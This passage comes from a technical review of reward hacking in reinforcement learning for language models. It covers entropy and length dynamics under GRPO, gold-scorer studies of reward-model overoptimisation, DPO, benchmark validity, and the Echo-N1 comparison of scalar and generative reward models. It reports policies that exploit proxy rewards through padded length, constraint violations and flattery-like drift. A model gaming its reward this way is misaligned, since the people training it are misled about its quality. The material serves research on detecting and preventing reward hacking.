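| 90% | 0.325 | −0.198 |

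Entropy rises until the old and new kinds of answer are equally common, then falls back to where it began. Entropy alone is not enough to detect hacking, because the curve would be identical whether the new kind was a sound method of proof or an empty phrase that a judge wrongly accepts. If the policy already wrote the new kind 60% of the time when training began, entropy would only fall.

The rise can also be too small to notice, because logged entropy is an average over all the tokens in a response. If the choice between the two kinds happens at a single token in a 500-token response, the rise from 0.325 to 0.693 adds less than 0.001 to the average. The text after the choice then has a larger effect. A stock phrase lowers the average, and long, varied text can raise it.

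### Whether entropy predicts performance

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty or any other protection for entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came within the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted the relation between performance $R$ and entropy with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. For illustration, take $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$. Accuracy is then 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The last figure, $b - a$, is the ceiling, and most of the gain has come before entropy runs out. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

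The relation applies to one way of training and is not a general law. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have produced different entropy patterns. When they held entropy higher, they found no relationship between entropy and performance.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether performance could improve without a fall in entropy. They measured a model's entropy before training and added an entropy bonus whenever it dropped below that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook an ordinary run whose entropy collapsed. In runs trained only on mathematics, entropy correlated negatively with average accuracy on a programming benchmark (−0.89) but positively with performance on instruction following (+0.63).

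Random rewards are a harder test of the covariance formula. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward with a coin flip. Random advantages have no correlation with the policy's probabilities, so the formula predicts no change in entropy, but entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The formula leaves out clipping and some smaller terms that matter when the covariance is zero. For a policy with two options and no clipping, those smaller terms lower entropy if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and raise it otherwise.

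Some of the coin-flip runs became more accurate as entropy rose, and others did so as it fell. On harder problems, one run settled at low entropy without becoming more accurate. A smooth fall in entropy is therefore not evidence that the policy has learned anything from the reward.

### How GRPO magnifies small score differences

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, closely spaced scores push the policy as hard as widely spaced ones. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1.118, and scores of 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 and 5.04 have a standard deviation of 0.01118, but both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the second group's advantages would be a hundred times smaller than the first's.

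Normalized advantages don't shrink overall as the responses in a group become more alike, because their squares always average 1 unless all the scores are equal. A 3-point difference in score early in training may reflect a real difference in quality, while a 0.03-point difference later, when every response is good, may reflect a longer closing paragraph. If the reward model consistently prefers longer endings, the effects of these small differences add up over many groups.

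An increase in the average score from 5.025 to 5.04 looks like a plateau on the reward curve, although the policy may be changing as fast as before. Entropy can also change quickly. The change predicted by the covariance formula is proportional to the advantage, so dividing the advantage by the standard deviation multiplies the predicted change by 89 for the closely spaced scores and by 0.89 for the others. These figures are calculated rather than measured in training runs, and a KL penalty or a falling learning rate would slow these changes.

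Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used one to study clipping in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. With this variant, updates become weaker as scores converge, but this also brings the slow learning that Razin and colleagues described.

### What drives entropy collapse and explosion

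In an entropy collapse, the policy puts almost all its probability on one token at each step, so the responses in a group tend to get the same reward and GRPO gets little training signal. In an entropy explosion, the probability spreads over more and more tokens, and the text can become incoherent. A uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.9 nats.

Clipping affects entropy by removing the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio. With the usual limit of 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 ends at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens that earned a reward, and making those tokens more likely would raise entropy. The lower limit applies to tokens in badly scored responses and keeps rare ones from disappearing.

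Park and colleagues found that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. With both at the usual 20%, the upper limit has the stronger effect under random rewards. This result depends on how confident the model is. In one of their runs, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they started from a model with random weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, clipping had no such effect. Correct rewards also lower entropy, which still fell under them when the upper limit was removed, though it rose under random rewards.

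Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% is a common remedy for entropy collapse. It prevented collapse in Jin and colleagues' runs and raised entropy. In Cui and colleagues' runs, it helped early on, but training later became unstable and performance declined. Such differences may be partly due to the number of updates made from each batch of responses. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates and found that with more updates, entropy fell faster under the usual limits and rose faster under the wider one.

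Removing clipping altogether can instead make training unstable. In one of Chen and colleagues' coin-flip runs, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on a mathematics benchmark within 100 steps. But around step 150 the gradients, which set the size of each update, exploded and performance dropped sharply. Jin and colleagues also trained without clipping and found no loss of stability when they made few updates per batch.

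The KL penalty also helps keep entropy up, because it ties the policy to a starting model whose entropy has not yet collapsed. Entropy stayed higher with the penalty in Cui and colleagues' runs, but accuracy got worse. A direct entropy bonus was difficult to tune, judging by the results for different coefficients.

| Change in settings | Entropy | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| No upper clipping limit (Park and colleagues) | higher | same average accuracy, but more problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
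| No lower clipping limit (Park and colleagues) | lower | slightly lower, within the variation between runs |
| KL penalty (Cui and colleagues) | stable | lower |
| Entropy bonus of 0.001 or less (Cui and colleagues) | little effect | not a remedy |
| Entropy bonus of 0.005 (Cui and colleagues) | stable | no better than other baselines |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01 (Cui and colleagues) | explosion | not a remedy |

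*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the policy's choices more random, delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. Training data also affects entropy, which Jin and colleagues generally found to be lower when the problems were less varied.

Cui and colleagues had more success by limiting the update only on tokens with very high covariance. Their Clip-Cov method drops some of these tokens from the update, while their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to them. The methods affected at most two tokens in a thousand, yet once entropy had levelled off in the ordinary run, it was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. KL-Cov also raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

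Training can still go wrong when entropy is healthy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes training without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy zigzagged. Another run, with Clip-Cov, did well early on, but its responses later became drastically shorter.

### Runaway length

Length changes according to a rule like the one for entropy. If an idealised update treats each response as a single choice, the average length $L$ changes by approximately

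$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[L] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(L, A)$$

Suppose the four responses that scored 5.01 to 5.04 have lengths of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, with longer responses scoring higher. The covariance is about 224, so the update lengthens the average response by 224η tokens. Scores of 1 to 4 would lengthen it by the same amount. A slight but consistent preference for longer answers can therefore make responses grow throughout training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies drift towards traits like length because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

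GRPO's formula also averages over the tokens in each response. A bad response of 2,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter as much correction per token as a bad response of 500 tokens with the same advantage, so long failures can persist. The averaging weakens the encouragement for long successes in the same way, so it can't explain all growth in length.

A maximum length limits how long responses can grow but does not remove the preference for longer ones. A program that looks for a final answer will fail a response cut off before reaching it, whereas a reward model might still give the unfinished text a high score. Cui and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 tokens in their comparison of entropy methods, so their results do not show how a different limit would affect training.

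*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of runaway length. The researchers trained a scalar reward model for creative writing on 200,000 pairs of responses in which humans had marked the better one. They then used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reward model's scores alone. This run reached the highest writing reward of the methods they compared, but its responses grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens while instruction following declined.

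| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the writing reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions, such as word counts) | 83.36% | 80.41% |
| ComplexBench (several constraints at once) | 74.78% | 68.42% |
| WriteEval (wins against reference answers chosen by experts) | 3.93% | 7.95% |

The researchers describe this as classic reward hacking and attribute the broken constraints to the long responses. But the reward model was meant to score only writing quality, so training did little to make the policy keep to a word limit. In their example, the prompt asks for an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that starts with "X". A slogan that follows these rules scores 8.9, and one that breaks them scores 9.0. In a group of just these two, GRPO would turn the 0.1 gap into an advantage of −1 for the first slogan and +1 for the second.

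The writing may have improved. The win rate on WriteEval doubled, and the score on another writing benchmark also rose, although the paper gives two different figures for that increase. However, language models judged both benchmarks and could have shared the reward model's bias toward long answers. The run clearly damaged instruction following, but its effect on writing quality is uncertain.

Liao and colleagues then added a second model to check the constraints and lowered the reward of every response that failed. They set the penalty for each group so that every failing response scored below the group's average. With this mixed reward, the policy's IFEval accuracy rose to 86.65%, length stayed under control, and scores on both writing benchmarks were higher than with the writing reward alone.

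Longer responses can also accompany real improvement. When Cui and colleagues used their covariance methods to keep entropy up, responses grew steadily and accuracy on checked mathematics problems was higher than in the ordinary runs.

### Which signals have given early warning

Cui and colleagues used entropy from the first 36 training steps to estimate where accuracy would level off, in runs where they did nothing to keep entropy from falling. Their rewards came from correctness checks, so the result doesn't show that entropy can be used to detect reward hacking early.

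Length is most useful alongside a separate measure of quality. In the writing run, the policy's outputs grew longer and its IFEval accuracy fell, both signs that the rising reward did not reflect better quality. A trainer could also measure the correlation between length and score within each group, which should indicate whether average length will rise or fall before it has changed much. This follows from the idealised formula, and real updates may differ.

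*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller experiment, in which a 124-million-parameter model was trained to combine three or four numbers into a target. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, the model might write 4+6=10, 10−2=8 and 8×3=24. A program can check every step, so the true reward is known exactly. The researchers used this true reward to train a reward model, then ran PPO separately with the true reward and the reward model.

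The policy kept improving when trained with the true reward, but with the reward model it improved for only about 2,500 steps. Its accuracy then fell below where it started, as it began to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. A strong KL penalty limited learning, and a weak one did not prevent the decline. A trainer could have stopped at the peak by monitoring accuracy on the puzzles.

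The researchers had already found a weakness before PPO, when they sampled several answers to each puzzle and used either the reward model or the true reward to pick the best.

| Puzzles | Answers to choose from | Accuracy, chosen by reward model | Accuracy, chosen by true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 5 | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| New types | 5 | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| New types | 20 | 12.7% | 26.9% |

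On familiar puzzles, selecting answers with the reward model worked almost as well as selecting them with the true reward. On new types of puzzle, the gap grew from about 4 percentage points to 14 as the number of answers increased. A larger set of answers was more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scored too highly, and further training has much the same effect. The test takes little compute because it doesn't change the policy, but it requires a reliable way to identify the best answer. For essays or advice, that means human judges or a gold scorer with errors of its own.

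## Scalar reward models measured against a gold scorer

Researchers must judge many responses to find the point where training starts to make answers worse, and paying people to do this is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model and treated its score as the truth. This design introduced the gold scorer, which researchers still use to measure reward hacking.

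### The design

The gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter scalar reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons. They kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold scorer.

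The gold scorer is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policy either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it changes the distribution of responses, and the resulting KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 5.9 nats when choosing from 1,000 responses and 10.0 when choosing from 60,000.

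### The two curves

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

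$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two formulas. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, which has the same symbol.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers kept this formula because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra coefficient.

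The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gain of $\beta d$. The gain falls to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

For example, if $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.48 when $\log d = 2$. At that point, $d$ is 7.4 and the KL divergence is 55.

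| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.02 |

In this example, the curve is flat near its peak. Stopping training at any KL divergence between 25 and 100 gives a gain within 6% of the best one.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

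$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, this is two thirds of a point. The policy always gains less than the proxy score suggests, but it never loses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In their reading, $\beta$ mostly measures this kind of failure, while noise makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

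### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.18 in the example above moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.48 to 1.86.

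More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons only lowered the test loss from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues did not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of model size.

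The researchers compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's errors sooner.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n only at a far higher KL divergence, and its quality also began to fall at a far higher divergence. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

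The formula also predicts the effect of training in rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to $d$, splitting $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the example, four rounds covering $d = 10$ in total would raise the gain from 1.39 to 4.17. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short.

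### Why the KL penalty did not help

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty, the standard protection against reward hacking, brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. They trained the same policy against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a lower KL divergence.

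At a given KL divergence, however, the proxy score was higher with a penalty than without one. This fits the theory of the KL-regularised objective, whose optimal policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence from the starting policy. The higher proxy score brought no measurable improvement in quality.

The penalty depends on how far the policy moves, not on the direction. A shift towards clearer explanations is penalized as much as an equally large shift towards flattery, so the proxy reward still determines which one training favours. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point, calling the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the proxy.

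Distance from the starting policy also predicts only imperfectly where the proxy is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that instead tries to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Runs with this method went past the KL divergences at which runs with an ordinary penalty failed, without a decline in gold score.

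The result may not hold for other training settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO and saw signs that the result was sensitive to them. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows the growth of the KL divergence. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. Later work has improved the trade-off between gold score and KL divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule.

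### Training without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on labelled pairs of responses, here from a fixed dataset. They treat

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

as an implicit reward, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty, and raise it for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With no separate model to exploit, they might seem immune to reward hacking.

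Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. In place of a gold scorer, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs free to move far from the starting policy often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

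Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as their formula. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it than the smallest one. The effect of size appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, but here the policy also supplies the reward, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

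Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little a finite set of comparisons determines about the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two responses have equal probability. A policy that produces each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always produces the third response, which doesn't appear in the data.

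### Separate budgets for divergence and data

Gao and colleagues left open how far a trainer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the KL divergence $K$ and the number of comparisons $M$ as separate budgets. Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The average gain in true reward is then at most

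$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Divergence from the starting policy sets the first limit on how much the average reward can rise. If rewards under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a divergence of $K$ can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the start of Gao and colleagues' curves, which grow with the square root of $K$.

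The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws. If the draws are normal, their expected maximum grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

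If $p$ is 0.01, the data limit is a gain of 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by 37%. The divergence at which the two limits meet rises from 5.3 to 9.9 nats, so a KL budget that suits one dataset will be too tight or too loose for another. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$.

They also prove a lower bound. For a suitable choice of comparisons, starting policy and proxy, the gain is at least a constant times

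$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

When both budgets are large, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. Both have the same form when labels are noisy, although the constant in the lower bound then depends on the amount of noise.

The theory describes an upper limit on true reward but does not explain the drop in Gao and colleagues' curves. In the construction behind the lower bound, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the labels, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. A drop requires a proxy with more systematic errors.

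To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer and trained scalar proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. These are the fits for the smallest proxy size.

| Best gold score grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
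|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over the faster alternatives, but for this proxy size they don't show which of the first two rows fits better. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the two larger sizes with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from that of more varied prompts.

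These fits include datasets well below the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed, so that threshold may be specific to their older models or setup. But Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and neither method can produce a kind of response absent from the starting policy's samples.

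### How well static accuracy predicts the curves

Measuring a full curve takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose reward models by static accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this practice with ten scalar models, each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model in turn acted as the gold scorer for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies. The gold score hardly fell with some gold scorers, but fell for nearly every proxy with others.

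Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied existing reward models instead of specially made ones. They took 14 that people use for mathematics, where a response can be checked against the known answer. For each, they sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the true score, $f$, and the proxy score, $g$. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one:

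$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

with $k$ the largest distance reached. A value of zero means that the proxy score matched the true score all the way. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took over 500,000 model calls, so the researchers looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They compared 16 designs, all based on whether a reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The table lists five, with results for one of their two policies.

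| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| one, written by a person | one, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| the same, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from the same GPT-4 version | 0.18 |
| the same, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| one in three styles | one in three styles | 0.41 |
| three, from various models | three, from various models | 0.94 |

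The first row is the design of the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and accuracy on it predicted almost nothing about overoptimisation. The correct solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. The last design removes such shortcuts by requiring a reward model to score all the correct solutions above all the incorrect ones, which come from many different models. Static accuracy can therefore predict overoptimisation well or hardly at all, depending on how researchers build the test set.

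The degree of overoptimisation, $\gamma$, also predicted how well policies did after PPO, with an r² above 0.7. It correlated strongly with best-of-n accuracy on the same problems too, but this is less informative because both measures come from the same kind of sampling. The benchmark design that best tracked $\gamma$ was not the best predictor of PPO results. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO results, while another had over 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing benchmarks only to match $\gamma$. Their PPO results cover at most ten reward models per policy, too few to rank similar designs with confidence.

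Newer benchmarks may do better. Malik and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from new human prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. They report that its results correlate highly with performance in both best-of-n and PPO. Static accuracy has been much less useful for direct preference methods. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but it came entirely from differences in model size.

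### Errors in the gold scorer

All the curves based on a gold scorer depend on a model that makes its own mistakes. An example from Gao and colleagues' experiments involves the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Responses to choose from | Answer picked by the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
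| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scores showed that the tornado was a mistake, but the gold scorer rated the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. The gold score therefore shows an improvement where a person would see a failure. Scores for single questions are noisier than the averages behind the curves, but averaging doesn't remove the gold scorer's consistent errors.

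The proxies are likely to share such errors because they learn from the gold scorer's labels, and a shared error doesn't show up as a difference between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues list the similarity between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human preferences. They also note that the design leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Both problems can make a policy look better than it is.

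*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores instead of the usual averages. It argues that averages hide disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which affect training most.

The gold scorer also has to be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter scalar model as the gold scorer for its smaller policies and proxies, but GPT-4.1 Nano for those with about 3 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues likewise used a larger judge to evaluate smaller generative judges. No more capable scorer exists for the strongest reward models, so researchers can only extrapolate to them from results with smaller proxies.

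In mathematics, researchers can check the gold scorer against known answers. Kim and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ with a strong reward model as the gold scorer and again with true correctness. Their best test design had an r² of 0.88 with the reward model and 0.94 with true correctness, and the same designs did badly with both. A learned gold scorer was therefore good enough to distinguish useful tests from useless ones in mathematics, where correctness is clear, but this does not validate gold scorers for essays or advice.

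## Training runs that compare scalar and generative reward models

In a direct comparison, researchers train the same policy twice, once against a scalar reward model and once against a generative one, and check which policy improves. Several groups published such comparisons in 2025, for dialogue, creative writing and image generation. The generative model usually produced the better policy, even when the scalar model had higher static accuracy. But most of the paired runs also differed in other ways, some of which reduce reward hacking by themselves.

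### Empathetic dialogue

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes how the company NatureSelect trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to be an AI companion. A reply that comforts one user can feel intrusive to another, so no program can check the answers. To build preference data, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro infer what each user needed, write replies of graded quality and rewrite the weaker ones into "golden" versions. Each training pair contained a golden reply and a lower-scoring one.

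They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on these pairs. The scalar model was WorldPM, an existing 72-billion-parameter model. The generative model, Empathy GenRM, infers a profile of the user from the conversation, reasons about which of two replies suits that user better, and picks one.

| Test pairs | WorldPM (scalar, 72B) | Empathy GenRM (32B) | Empathy GenRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
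| From the same source as the training data | 98.0% | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| With replies from a different language model | 78.3% | 69.0% | 53.5% |

The generative model was scored more strictly than WorldPM. It got credit for a pair only if it picked the right reply in both orders, so independent random guesses would succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%. If a judge is right in both orders on a share $q$ of pairs, its average accuracy in a single order lies between $q$ and $(1+q)/2$. For the 32-billion-parameter judge, that range is 93.3% to 96.7% on familiar data and 69.0% to 84.5% on shifted data. WorldPM was therefore more accurate on familiar data under either scoring rule, but on shifted data the generative model might have matched or beaten it if both had been scored the same way.

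The scalar model did much worse in reinforcement learning. Within a few steps of training against WorldPM, the policy's responses grew until they hit the maximum length. This happened with both GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that, among other changes, raises the upper clipping limit and skips prompts on which every response gets the same reward. With Empathy GenRM, the reward grew steadily and almost linearly.

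Policy entropy followed a similar curve in both runs, rising and then falling. Under WorldPM, reward and response length climbed along with entropy, and the reward neared its maximum as entropy peaked and began to fall. Under Empathy GenRM, the reward rose steadily. Entropy can rise and fall this way when a policy adopts any new kind of response, good or bad, so response length, rather than the shape of the entropy curve, distinguished the two runs.

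A steadily rising reward doesn't show that the replies improved. Raychev and colleagues, for example, found that gold ratings could fall after a peak under generative judges too. The evidence on quality comes from tests of the finished Echo-N1 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Echo-N1's replies to the original Qwen model's in 79.9% of comparisons. In simulated conversations, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 cases, while the original model failed in all of them. But Gemini also wrote the training replies and scored the simulated conversations, so the policy could have scored well by matching Gemini's preferences. The tests don't include a policy trained on WorldPM, so the comparison between the two reward models rests mainly on their training curves.

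### Other differences between the Echo-N1 runs

The scalar and generative runs differed in at least five ways besides the form of the output.

| Feature | Basic scalar run | Generative run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reward model | 72 billion parameters | at most 32 billion |
| Written reasoning | none | yes, including a profile of the user |
| Reference answer | none | one for each prompt |
| Reward | unscaled real number | 1 for beating the reference answer, otherwise 0 |
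| Second reward model | none described | a judge of how human the reply sounds |

Zhang and colleagues tested two of these features on WorldPM. Without a reference answer, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When they instead rewarded each reply with WorldPM's estimate of the probability that it was better than a fixed, high-scoring reference answer, hacking began after about 4,000 samples and the reward rose more smoothly. Replacing this probability with a binary win-or-lose reward also delayed hacking. Since a reference answer and a binary reward partly protect a scalar model, generated text can't explain all of the generative run's stability.

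A small example shows why a binary reward might help. Suppose a scalar model scores the reference answer at 2 and four of the policy's replies at 3, 4, 5 and 6, with longer replies scoring higher.

| Reward used | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
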